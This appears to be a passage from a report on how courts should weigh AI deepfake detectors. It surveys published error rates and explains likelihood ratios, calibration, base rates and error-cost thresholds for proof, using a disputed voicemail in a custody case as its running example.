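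The husband could easily fix some of these failures by testing the original file and disclosing every other detector he tried. An expert could testify for him, but would need information that only the company has. Because of the monthly updates, the version that produced the 97% may no longer exist by the time of the trial, in which case the woman could not repeat the test.

The company could fix most of the remaining problems by keeping old versions available, letting outside researchers test them, and publishing separate rates of false alarms and missed fakes for voicemails instead of one overall accuracy figure. Even then, the expert should not present the detector's 97% score as the probability that the voicemail is fake unless someone has shown that its scores can be read that way.

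A tool that checks signed provenance records would do much better, because anyone with the file and the public key can repeat its calculation. It makes no prediction, so it probably falls outside the draft's definition of artificial intelligence. The opposing party could still dispute who held the key and whether the device recorded a real event.

### Whether a detector's result is enough to open an inquiry

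The husband might not need to show the screenshot to the jury. Under draft Rule 901(c), he could show it to the judge as evidence of fabrication, and if the judge found it sufficient, the woman would have to meet the higher standard of proof. The judge could consider the screenshot even if Rule 702 or draft Rule 707 would keep it from the jury, because under Rule 104(a) the only evidence rules that bind a judge when deciding admissibility are those on privilege.

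The judge may consider the screenshot, but it may not be sufficient, and the draft leaves some doubt about how to measure sufficiency. Its text requires "evidence sufficient to support a finding", a phrase that courts normally use for what a jury could find. On a strict reading, the husband would need evidence that a jury could properly hear, which would exclude the bare screenshot. But the draft's note refers to enough "information" for a "reasonable person", which suggests that the judge may rely on less formal material. The committee should settle this before it publishes the rule.

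A fair argument supports the looser reading. A detector's result may be the only technical evidence a party without money can get, and the first showing is meant to be easier than proving fabrication. Always requiring an expert would prevent some poor litigants from challenging fabricated evidence.

However, accepting an unsupported result would defeat the purpose of the first showing, since the husband could keep trying detectors until one gave a false alarm. Brinsa lists eight kinds of supporting fact that Capra has proposed, and none is a detector's result. They are only examples, so a detector's result is not ruled out.

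A judge should therefore treat a detector's result as sufficient alone only if the opponent identifies the version used and the file tested, discloses the other tools tried, and shows a low false-alarm rate on similar recordings. Otherwise, the result could still add to other evidence, such as a phone company log showing no call from the former husband's number that day. It could also justify a narrow order to produce the original voicemail and the phone's record of receiving it. The judge should not let an examiner copy everything on the woman's phone because of a screenshot, since her former husband may be more interested in the phone's contents than in whether the voicemail is real.

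## How often AI tools call genuine media fake

The former husband's screenshot would be stronger evidence if he could show that his detector seldom flags genuine voicemails. Showing this requires tests on genuine recordings, but some published tests use only fakes. Others report a single accuracy figure, which combines the false-alarm rate among genuine items with the missed-fake rate among fakes, even though a tool can have a low rate of one error and a very high rate of the other.

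### Five pictures from politicians

On 7 October 2026 Google opened a public website for its SynthID watermark detector. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as an easy way to check whether content came from Google's AI or its partners' tools. Two weeks later Full Fact reported that the detector had marked five apparently real images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after Full Fact's investigation.

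False alarms of this kind should be very rare, because the developer of a watermark detector can set its threshold so that an unmarked picture almost never matches the hidden pattern by chance. If the detector flags a photograph, either software from Google or a partner has processed it, or the result is a false alarm.

Light editing could explain some of the five results. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) announced that Google Photos would add the watermark to pictures edited with Reimagine, a generative editing feature. If an aide used Reimagine to replace a grey sky, the picture would carry the watermark and the words "made or edited" would be accurate, but a politician who didn't know about the edit could honestly deny using AI.

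But at least some of the five results were probably false alarms. Google decided to update the detector, which is more likely if the tool was faulty than if all five results were correct, though a company might also update a tool to make correct results less misleading. Establishing whether any one picture was wrongly flagged would require the original camera file and a record of every program that opened it. Tellerrandstories (2026), a German website, had already complained to Google that SynthID flags photographs edited with professional techniques such as selective masking, but that complaint is unconfirmed and adds little evidence.

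### When a chatbot passes on the result

A chatbot can give a wrong answer even when its watermark detector reads the file correctly. Lead Stories (2026), an American fact-checking site, gave Gemini two files in the same chat, one with a SynthID watermark and one without. The result for the first file seemed to carry over to the second. Gemini gave a false alarm on a real image checked after an AI image, and it missed the watermark in a video checked after an unmarked image. Several staff members reproduced the pattern with different files. Lead Stories suspected that the fault lay in the link between the detector and the chatbot, since OpenAI had offered its own detector as a separate tool.

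Users who know about this error can therefore avoid it easily by starting a new chat for each file. Those who don't would naturally put a suspicious picture and a genuine one in the same chat to compare them.

These answers can change from one check to the next, as they did for the doctored White House photograph. Gemini's first answer to The Intercept was that the altered copies probably involved Google AI and that the version posted by Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, appeared to be the original. Google confirmed the watermark, but later checks of the same picture contradicted the first result. The reporters also had an account from the arrested woman's lawyer, who was there and said she was not crying, although the picture showed her in tears.

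Google's standalone website doesn't use a chatbot, but people can still ask Gemini. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) had Google's AI generate a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini's answer described it as a real photograph of the two men with Grimace added. The answer correctly mentioned AI, but it was a missed fake for anyone wondering whether Trump and Paxton had met that day.

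### Chatbots and Sora videos

In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They made 20 videos promoting false claims with OpenAI's video generator Sora and removed its visible logo with a free online tool. They asked each chatbot two questions about every video: "is this real" and "is this AI-generated".

| Chatbot | Failed to identify the fake, logo removed | Failed to identify the fake, logo visible |
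|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

These failures include refusals to answer, which are much less harmful than calling a fake authentic. But the chatbots often did call fakes authentic. All three said a fake video of an airline worker ejecting a passenger over a political hat was real. Grok attributed a video that still carried the logo to "Sora News", which does not exist. An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests.

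The test included no genuine videos, so it cannot give a false-alarm rate. A chatbot that called every video AI-generated would have scored perfectly. The companies have also updated their chatbots since January 2026, so the percentages may no longer apply. Full Fact's trial of chatbots reported a number of errors but no false-alarm rate.

### Five detectors on genuine war photographs

In a later NewsGuard test, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) took 15 authentic images of the Iran war from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Google Earth. They used ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to make two edited versions of each. The light edit asked for better lighting and a blurred background, and the heavy edit asked for a change in meaning, such as a missile hitting a ship or smoke over a nuclear facility. They ran all 45 images through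 the free or cheapest versions of five detectors and counted any score of 50% or more as a finding of AI.

| Detector | Genuine photos flagged (false alarms) | Lightly edited photos flagged | Heavily altered photos passed as real (missed fakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 0% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 27% or 40% |
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 20% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 67% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 7% |

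(NewsGuard gives two incompatible figures for Hive, nine of the 15 altered photos caught and a detection rate of 73%.)

ScamAI and Sightengine had similar overall accuracy on the genuine and heavily altered photographs, at 70% and 67%. But ScamAI labeled six of the 15 real photographs fake, while Sightengine labeled none of them fake and missed ten of the 15 fakes. Sightengine would therefore better suit a photographer accused of fabrication, and ScamAI would better suit an editor trying to keep fakes out of a newspaper.

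The lightly edited photographs are harder to score. A detector that flags them is right that AI processed the file, and ScamAI's co-founder defended its results on that ground, since even a filter leaves traces of AI editing. But flagging them is a false alarm if the question is whether the ship was really in the harbour, because most of those photographs are presumably still genuine in that sense. Counting them as genuine raises AI or Not's false-alarm rate from 7% to 47% and ScamAI's from 40% to 67%. A court would have to look at each picture, because blurring a background could also remove something that matters.

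Fifteen photographs are too few to rank the detectors precisely. A detector that wrongly flags one genuine photograph in ten would still get all 15 right about a fifth of the time, so Hive and Sightengine could have that error rate even though they flagged none. ScamAI wrongly flagged 40%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. The test is better evidence that advertised accuracy doesn't carry over to news photographs. ScamAI claims 95.3% accuracy, and AI or Not claims 98.9% on a public academic collection.

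Hive's accuracy depends heavily on the material. *Organic or Diffused* (Ha et al., 2024) tested it on human and AI-generated art. Hive flagged none of the human art as AI-generated and missed only about 3% of the AI images. It missed many more of NewsGuard's altered photographs, perhaps because most of each photograph was real.

Detectors showed the same weakness on an older and much larger benchmark. Chandra and colleagues (2025) built *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from material that people circulated in 2024, including 1,975 images and many hours of video and audio in 52 languages. They measured detectors by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine item. For open-source detectors, it was 45% to 50% lower than on earlier academic benchmarks. The measure is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a threshold, but for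 the same reason it does not show how often a detector would flag a victim's genuine video as fake.

### Why genuine files get flagged

Detection companies most often cite compression to explain why their tools call genuine media fake. Social networks and messaging apps shrink and recompress uploads, which destroys fine detail that a detector may need. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that resizing and compression can cause false alarms, and ScamAI's co-founder said detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image.

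Detectors can also learn to treat compression as a sign of authenticity. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt et al., 2024) examined GenImage, a dataset widely used to train detectors. Its real pictures were JPEG files and its generated pictures were not, so detectors partly learned to recognise JPEG compression. When the researchers removed this difference and a similar one in image size, detectors did more than 11 percentage points better on pictures from unfamiliar generators. A detector trained on the original dataset might flag a genuine photograph because it lacks the usual compression, while another detector might flag one because it has too much. Developers should therefore test the same genuine files before and after they pass through particular apps.

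In low light, a camera sensor captures little signal and a lot of random grain. The phone's processing smooths the grain away, leaving the clean, soft surfaces that people associate with generated images. ZeroGPT's chief executive also listed unusual lighting, high contrast and blur among the causes of false alarms, and said that photographs from conflict zones often have several of them. Photographs of assaults at night often do too.

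Cosmetic enhancement can have the same effect on video. During the Iran war, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that a missile had killed or maimed him. Hive rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and social media users cited the result as proof of his death. Blachez and colleagues report that other pictures and videos from the same café confirmed it was real. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background. Hive had no false alarms on NewsGuard's 15 unedited photographs, but that result doesn't show how reliable it is on edited video.

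Some genuine material resembles what generators produce. *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) relays reports that four music detectors, SubmitHub, Let's Submit, TrackVerifier and ACRCloud, have flagged songs made by people. Electronic music is affected most, including tracks from the 1980s. The reports give no rates, but the old tracks are unusually clear evidence of false alarms because nobody could have made them with today's generators. Developers could easily measure false alarms on recordings of that age. They would also need to test recent material, because phones now process pictures differently from cameras made in 2005.

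Error rates can also depend on who is in the recording. *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (Trinh and Liu, 2021) tested three deepfake detectors and found that error rates differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between groups defined by race and gender. Those errors include missed fakes, so the figure does not show which groups face more false alarms. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) measured false alarms on written text. On average, seven detectors flagged 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but almost none of the essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors probably treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI. A voice detector could make a similar mistake with an accent that was rare among its developers' genuine recordings. Its overall false-alarm rate might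 still look excellent, because few speakers in the test would have that accent.

### Evidence from conflict zones

Human rights investigators face many of these conditions at once. Their recordings often come from cheap phones, show violence in poor light, feature languages that developers neglect, and pass through several apps before anyone examines them. In October 2023, the detector AI or Not labelled a photograph of a burnt body as AI-generated. Israel's government had shared the photograph after the Hamas attack, and people used the result to accuse it of faking an atrocity. Hany Farid examined the photograph for 404 Media and found no sign that AI had made it.

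WITNESS, an organisation that helps people film human rights abuses, runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which puts difficult recordings before forensic experts. In a 2023 TED talk, its director, Sam Gregory, described three audio clips that people had called fake:

- For a clip from Sudan, experts used a system trained on more than a million examples of synthetic speech and concluded, almost without doubt, that the clip was authentic.
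- For a clip from West Africa, they could reach no conclusion, because it had come through Twitter and had background noise.
- For leaked audio of an Indian politician, they built a model of his voice from almost an hour of genuine samples. They found that the audio was at least partly real, despite his claims that AI had made all of it.

These cases show what expert work adds to a detector, although no one can estimate an error rate from three selected cases. The experts obtained genuine speech from the politician for comparison, which an ordinary user of a detection website would not do. They also left the West African clip unresolved. A website that labels every score above 50% "AI" would have given an answer about that clip, but the noise and compression would have made the answer unreliable.

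### Whether detection can last

Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the federal evidence committee that she expected no scientific method for detecting AI images, which is a prediction about software. Devin Norder of Meta spoke only about what people can distinguish, so he could be right even if software still detected every fake.

A mathematical argument supports Anderson. Generators improve by making their output statistically closer to real images. The total variation distance measures how far apart the two kinds of image are, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. For any detector that works from the image alone:

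share of fakes caught − share of genuine images flagged ≤ total variation distance

If the total variation distance between the distributions of genuine and fake images falls to 0.1, a detector that catches half of all fakes must flag at least 40% of genuine images, however well it is engineered. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) used this kind of reasoning for text in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, but the inequality also applies to images and audio.

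But nobody knows how small the distance will become. Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that small differences add up when a detector has more material. A ten-minute video should therefore be easier to judge than one photograph, but neighbouring frames are so alike that the advantage is smaller than the number of frames suggests. Current detectors have not reached Anderson's limit either. The detector AI or Not correctly classified 29 of the 30 genuine and heavily altered photographs in NewsGuard's test.

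Watermarking avoids the problem because the generator deliberately makes its output different from real images. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in a picture that appeared to show Senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed, exposing a fake that had spread on Reddit and X. According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the mark had survived screenshots across several platforms. Gemini also identified all five images that NewsGuard made with Google's generator, even though NewsGuard had removed the visible marks.

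These successes depend on the faker using a generator that adds a watermark. Someone who wants to fabricate evidence can use one that doesn't, including one running on a private computer, so watermarks may catch many careless fakers but few determined ones.

Someone could also use a watermark to discredit a genuine photograph. Google watermarks pictures that people edit with its AI, so a person could use it to make a small change to a real photograph of police violence, post the watermarked copy and invite everyone to check it. The detector would correctly report that AI had made or edited the copy. The photographer would then need to produce the original without the watermark and show that it came first.

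## How much a detector's result proves

Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. It is then 18 times as likely to flag a fake clip as a genuine one (90 ÷ 5). Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. A result with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way and so proves nothing, while a ratio below 1 is evidence that the clip is genuine.

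A ratio of 18 does not mean that the clip is 18 times more likely to be fake than genuine. That also depends on how likely it was to be fake before anyone ran the detector. Bayes' rule combines the two, and is simplest when written with odds:

odds of a fake after the result = odds of a fake before the result × likelihood ratio

### Ten thousand clips

Suppose people submit 10,000 clips to the invented detector, and 200 of them are fake. The detector flags 180 of the fakes, but also 490 of the 9,800 genuine clips, so only 27% of its flags are right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds that a clip is fake start at 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. The detector flags fakes 18 times as often as genuine clips, so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 49. If 3,000 of the clips are fake instead, 89% of the same detector's flags are right.

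A clean result has its own likelihood ratio. The detector rates 10% of fakes and 95% of genuine clips as clean, so a clean result divides the odds that a clip is fake by 9.5.

| | 2% of clips are fake | 30% of clips are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 180 | 2,700 |
| Genuine clips flagged | 490 | 350 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 89% |
| Fakes passed | 20 | 300 |
| Genuine clips passed | 9,310 | 6,650 |
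| Share of clean results that are wrong | 0.2% | 4.3% |

The figure of 0.2% looks impressive, but a tool that passed every clip without examining it would be wrong only 2% of the time.

Real detectors can be much better at one job than the other. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, tested 24 AI models on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. The error rates they report give these likelihood ratios:

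| Model | A flag multiplies the odds of a fake by | A clean result divides them by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 38 | 2.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 18 | 2.3 |
| PE-518 | 13 | 1.3 |
| FakeVLM | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| PGC | 1.1 | 1.0 |

A flag from Kimi-K3 is as strong evidence as a flag from the invented detector, but a clean result from Kimi-K3 is much weaker evidence because it misses 43% of the fakes. FakeVLM caught more fakes than any other model, but its flags are almost no evidence of fakery because it also flagged half of the genuine photographs. Even the high ratios are rough estimates. Gemini's ratio of 38, for example, is based on only ten false alarms, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to about 80.

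### Why nobody knows the base rate for disputed exhibits

Nobody knows whether the share of fakes among court exhibits is nearer 2% or 30%. The federal survey of judges cannot settle this, because it counted challenged recordings, some of which may have been genuine. Disputed exhibits are also unrepresentative. Honest people dispute recordings they know are fabricated, which raises the share of fakes, but guilty people dispute genuine recordings, which lowers it.

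Even someone who could count fakes perfectly would have to choose which group of exhibits to count. The threatening voicemail belongs to several groups: all voicemails that parties offer in court, those offered in custody disputes, and those whose supposed speaker denies leaving them. Each group could contain a different share of fakes.

A company could try to estimate the share of fakes among its users' uploads from the number its detector flags. If the hypothetical detector flags 670 of 10,000 uploads and its error rates are correct, 200 of the uploads must be fake. But if it flags 6.7% of genuine uploads instead of 5%, all 10,000 could be genuine. The estimate would also apply only to that site's uploads, which may have little in common with disputed exhibits.

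A judge must also weigh the other evidence. Suppose a judge initially puts the chance that the voicemail is cloned at 10%. A flag with a ratio of 18 raises that to 67%. The phone company then produces a record of a call from the former husband's number at the right time. If such a record is 50 times more probable for a genuine voicemail than for a cloned one, the chance of a clone falls to about 4%. The figure of 50 would be much too high if a forger could have timed the clone to match a real call. The detector cannot do this calculation because it has only the sound file.

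A developer can still show how likely a flag is to be correct at several base rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends. The paper's hypothetical defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest interactions. Of its interventions, 48% are justified when one interaction in 100 is an attack, but fewer than 1% are justified when only one in 10,000 is an attack.

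### What "97% AI-generated" means

Most people would take the husband's screenshot to mean a 97% chance that the voicemail is fake. That reading is justified only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 97% of the recordings it scores at 97% are fake. *QBFF* (2026), a paper on synthetic speech, points out that a detector can separate real from fake well without being calibrated. For example, a detector that gave every fake 97% and every genuine recording 90% would separate them perfectly, but none of the recordings it scored at 90% would be fake.

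Even a calibrated score depends on the share of fakes in the collection used to calibrate the detector. If half of that collection was fake, a score of 97% raises the odds that a clip is fake from even to 97 to 3, a likelihood ratio of about 32. Among the 10,000 clips of which 2% are fake, a clip with that score would have a 40% chance of being fake. The images in *VendorBench-100* (2026), a benchmark for deepfake detectors, are 79% fake by design. If a detector were calibrated on a collection with that mix, a score of 97% would mean a likelihood ratio of only about 9, and the chance that a clip with that score was fake would fall to 15%.

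An examiner can work out a likelihood ratio for a particular score by running the detector on many genuine and cloned recordings that resemble the disputed one. If 40 of 1,000 cloned voicemails score about 97%, and 2 of 1,000 genuine ones do, the ratio is 20. A ratio based on the score uses more of the evidence than a flag does, because a clip just above the detector's threshold gets the same flag as one far above it. The preprint *Score-based Likelihood Ratios for Deepfake Image Evidence* proposes such a method for pictures.

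In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) do something similar for speech. They trained five small detectors, each to find one flaw of synthetic speech, such as inconsistent pitch or over-smoothed sound. They converted each score into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio and added the results, so an examiner can see how much each flaw contributed to the total. They call the work preliminary.

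Without such a conversion, percentages from different detectors are not comparable. On 5 December 2026, an X user posted a video of a woman freeing a doe from a crash barrier. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that it was AI-generated. The post carried a label saying so, and the barrier kept changing shape. The detectors AI or Not and FauxLens scored the video at 73% and 86%, while Sightengine and Hive scored a thumbnail from it at 99% and 99.9%.

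All four detectors were right about the doe, but the odds implied by 99.9% are about 370 times as high as those implied by 73%, so the scores cannot all be the probability that this clip is fake. Testing a thumbnail instead of the video may explain some of the difference. Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* that one detector can give very different scores to copies of the same picture that websites have recompressed, resized or cropped.

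### When detectors agree

Agreement between detectors is the strongest evidence when their errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Two independent flags with ratios of 18 each would have a combined ratio of 324. Among the 10,000 clips, 2% of which are fake, the second flag would raise the chance that a clip is fake from 27% to 87%. But if the two detectors were copies of the same program, they would always agree, and the second flag would add no evidence.

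Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, measured how far detectors are from being independent of one another by running three open-source detectors on 2,000 AI-generated images and 2,000 genuine photographs. At least one detector flagged 20.7% of the genuine photographs, but two or more flagged only 1.7%. Requiring two flags also reduced the share of fakes caught from 96% to 69%.

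Requiring agreement therefore helped a great deal, but less than it would have if the detectors' errors had been independent. Two of the detectors raised nearly all the false alarms, flagging 336 and 110 of the genuine photographs. If their errors had been independent, they would both have flagged about 18 of the same photographs, but they both flagged about 33. Multiplying their separate likelihood ratios gives 73, which overstates the evidence by about three-quarters, because the true ratio when both flagged an image was about 42.

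Detectors from the same developer can overlap more in what they miss. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which examined two text detectors from one company, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI-written texts that the other detector missed, but only 4% of those it caught. Treating the two as independent would "count the same evidence twice". Scottish criminal law addresses a similar concern about witnesses. Ali notes that it requires evidence of crucial facts from a second, independent source.

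Several detectors can also wrongly agree that an image is real. Yu and colleagues found that at least three-quarters of their 24 models labeled the same 37% of AI images as real. A long list of clean results may therefore show only that the models miss the same fakes.

If the husband ran ten independent detectors like the invented one and showed only a result that flagged the voicemail, that result's ratio would be about 2.5 instead of 18. The ratio would fall because almost every fake would be flagged by at least one of the ten, but so would 40% of genuine voicemails.

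### What forensic institutes recommend

Forensic scientists already use likelihood ratios for evidence such as DNA and fingerprints. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015) published a guideline on reporting the strength of evidence. The Netherlands Forensic Institute, which has used the approach throughout its work since 2010, says the network wants nearly sixty laboratories to adopt it (*European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, 2015). *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) lists other supporters, including the American Statistical Association and the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales.

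Under this approach, the examiner reports only the ratio. The court chooses the starting odds from the other evidence and works out the final probability itself. An examiner who reported that flagged clips are 89% likely to be fake would have chosen a base rate of 30% for the court. How high the final probability must be before the court acts is a separate question.

Laboratories often translate the ratio into words. On a scale that Morrison and colleagues adapt from ENFSI's, a ratio of 18 counts as "moderate support" for the clip being fake. A clean result from the hypothetical detector would be "weak support" for the clip being genuine. Both phrases sound far less conclusive than "97% AI-generated".

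The examiner also has to compare the right explanations. A voice examiner normally asks whether the husband or somebody else is speaking, but a good clone of his voice can produce a high ratio. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, tested this with a practising Czech examiner and 20 recordings. The four genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388 in favour of the same speaker. Two of four recordings cloned with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service, received 32.7 and 14.9. The examiner did not mark either as possibly synthetic, despite being told to consider that possibility.

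Because the study used one examiner and so few recordings, it shows that this can happen but not how often. Malinka and colleagues advise examiners to report the speaker's identity and the recording's origin separately, and to call the origin inconclusive unless the laboratory has validated and calibrated its detector for conditions like those in the case. The Dutch institute has its own deepfake test, which looks for signs of blood flow in faces. According to Dutch News' *Dutch forensic experts develop deepfake video detector* (2025), the institute was using the test only as a supporting technique because it was not yet fully validated for court.

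### What can go wrong with a likelihood ratio

**The choice of comparison recordings can greatly change the ratio.** Suppose a detector catches 90% of clones but also flags 0.5% of genuine studio recordings and 15% of genuine compressed voicemails. An examiner who used the studio recordings would report a ratio of 180, and one who used the voicemails would report 6, though both did the arithmetic correctly. The court can guard against this by asking which recordings the examiner used and why they are comparable to the exhibit.

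Where no suitable recordings exist, some guidelines let examiners estimate the probabilities from experience. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features were and were off by 20 percentage points on average.

**People misread the ratio.** Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how people without forensic training understand such evidence. Most participants gave it far too little weight, and often treated a ratio of a million as if it were less than ten. Explaining the ratio barely helped. In one experiment, 7 of 232 people who heard an explanation updated their beliefs correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who did not. (These figures leave out people who might have reached the right answer by mistake.)

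People also make the opposite error, the prosecutor's fallacy, by treating the ratio as the final odds. This is probably the greater danger with AI detectors. Someone who reads a ratio of 18 as odds of 18 to 1 thinks a flagged clip is 95% likely to be fake, when among the 10,000 clips the true figure could be 27%. Giving the ratio too little weight loses only fairly modest evidence. Morrison and colleagues still prefer the likelihood ratio because they consider the alternatives logically indefensible, but conclude that research has not yet found the best way to present it.

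**New generators make the ratio out of date.** In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) studied three detectors trained on swapped faces. The worse a detector was at recognising a generator's fakes, the less its scores matched the true frequencies. Calibrating on older fakes did not solve this, but calibrating on labelled examples from the new generator did. Courts often can't use that remedy because nobody knows which generator the alleged forger used.

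When a detector starts missing more fakes, its clean results lose value faster than its flags do. If a new generator halves the hypothetical detector's catch rate to 45%, a flag multiplies the odds of a fake by 9 instead of 18, while a clean result divides them by only 1.7 instead of 9.5.

A detector's false alarm rate is easier to establish than its detection rate, because a laboratory can measure it on genuine recordings without knowing anything about the generator. The false alarm rate also limits how much a flag can prove. If a detector flags 5% of genuine recordings like the exhibit, the likelihood ratio for a flag cannot exceed 20, even if the detector catches every fake.

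## Standards of proof as a balance of error costs

When 30% of clips are fake, a clip flagged by the hypothetical detector is 89% likely to be fake. Whether that is enough to call the clip fake depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Courts face a similar choice at the end of a trial and use three main standards for how sure the decision-maker must be.

### Three standards

In most civil cases, the party with the burden of persuasion needs only a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that its claim is more than 50% likely to be true.

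American courts require clear and convincing evidence when a mistake would do one side unusual harm. A state must meet this standard before it ends a parent's rights to a child or commits someone to a psychiatric hospital. In *Colorado v. New Mexico* (1984), the Supreme Court said the standard requires a claim to be "highly probable".

The Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. Justice John Harlan explained in a concurrence that this standard reflects society's view that convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go free.

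These standards apply to the facts that decide a case, and all three require more proof than is needed to put a recording before a jury. Courts mostly refuse to put numbers on the two higher standards, but in *United States v. Fatico* (1978) Judge Jack Weinstein asked his fellow judges in Brooklyn to do so. Those who gave figures put clear and convincing evidence at 60% to 75% and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 76% to 95%. The lowest figure for convicting a defendant, 76%, was therefore almost the same as another judge's 75% for clear and convincing evidence.

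### From error costs to a threshold

Harlan's opinion cited John Kaplan's *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), which uses the harm from each of a jury's two possible mistakes to work out how sure the jury should be. The same reasoning applies to deciding whether a tool should call a clip fake. Let p be the probability that the clip is fake, C the harm from a false alarm, and M the harm from a missed fake.

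1. If the tool says "fake", it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C.
2. If it passes the clip, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × M.
3. Saying "fake" is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C is less than p × M.
4. Rearranging gives the rule:

say "fake" only if p > C / (C + M)

The threshold depends only on how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed fake. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the preponderance standard. The English judge William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false alarm is likewise ten times as bad as a missed fake, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Benjamin Franklin preferred a ratio of a hundred to one, which gives about 99%.

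Bayes' rule then shows how strong a detector's result has to be.

| Cost of a false alarm, relative to a missed fake | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed if 30% of clips are fake | Likelihood ratio needed if 2% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2.3 | 49 |
| 3 times | 75% | 7 | 147 |
| 10 times | 91% | 23 | 490 |
| 100 times | 99% | 233 | 4,900 |

The hypothetical detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 18. Where 30% of clips are fake, a flagged clip has an 89% chance of being fake, which meets the threshold for equal error costs but not the one based on Blackstone's ratio. Of the 3,050 clips that the detector flags, 2,700 are fake and 350 are genuine. If both kinds of error cost one unit, calling all the flagged clips fake costs 350 units and accepting them all as genuine costs 2,700. If a false alarm costs ten units and a missed fake still costs one, calling them all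 fake costs 3,500, so accepting them costs less even though nearly nine in ten are fake.

Catching more fakes would not change this, because the detector's 5% false-alarm rate caps its likelihood ratio at 20, below the 23 required in the table. To satisfy Blackstone's ratio while catching 90% of fakes, the detector would need a false-alarm rate below about 4%. Where only 2% of clips are fake, that rate would have to be below 0.2%. Few detectors in published tests come close to that on difficult material.

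Under Blackstone's ratio, convicting one innocent person is worse than letting ten guilty people escape. The ratio compares the harm of the two mistakes, though it is easy to misread as a forecast of how often each will happen. A tool that followed it here would ignore the detector's flags and miss all 3,000 fakes.

### Whose costs count

Kaplan's formula does not specify whose costs to use, and the company running a tool may bear very different costs from the people whose media the tool judges. Insurers are already worried about fabricated claims. In an article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules excerpts, the forensic examiner Lars Daniel cites a British loss adjuster that reported a 300% rise in suspected fake documents in early 2023.

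If an insurer accepts a fabricated photograph of a flooded kitchen, it pays money it does not owe. If it rejects a genuine one, it keeps money it owes but may lose a customer or a lawsuit. An insurer that considered rejecting a genuine photograph half as bad as accepting a fake would reject any photograph that was more than 33% likely to be fake. A homeowner wrongly rejected is left with a ruined kitchen and a reputation for fraud, and might reasonably consider that error ten times as bad as accepting a fake, which implies a threshold of 91%. The insurer would therefore reject a photograph that was 60% likely to be fake, while the homeowner would want it accepted. Because the insurer chooses the tool, the homeowner's losses will affect the threshold only if a regulator or court requires the insurer to consider them, or the insurer feels morally obliged to.

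Counting the harm to everyone does not always favour a high threshold. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana told NBC News that his wife could easily clone his voice, create a threatening message and take it to a courthouse. He said a judge would sign the restraining order "every single time", and that he would lose his house. But if a judge wrongly decides that a woman faked a threatening voicemail, she loses protection from the man who left it.

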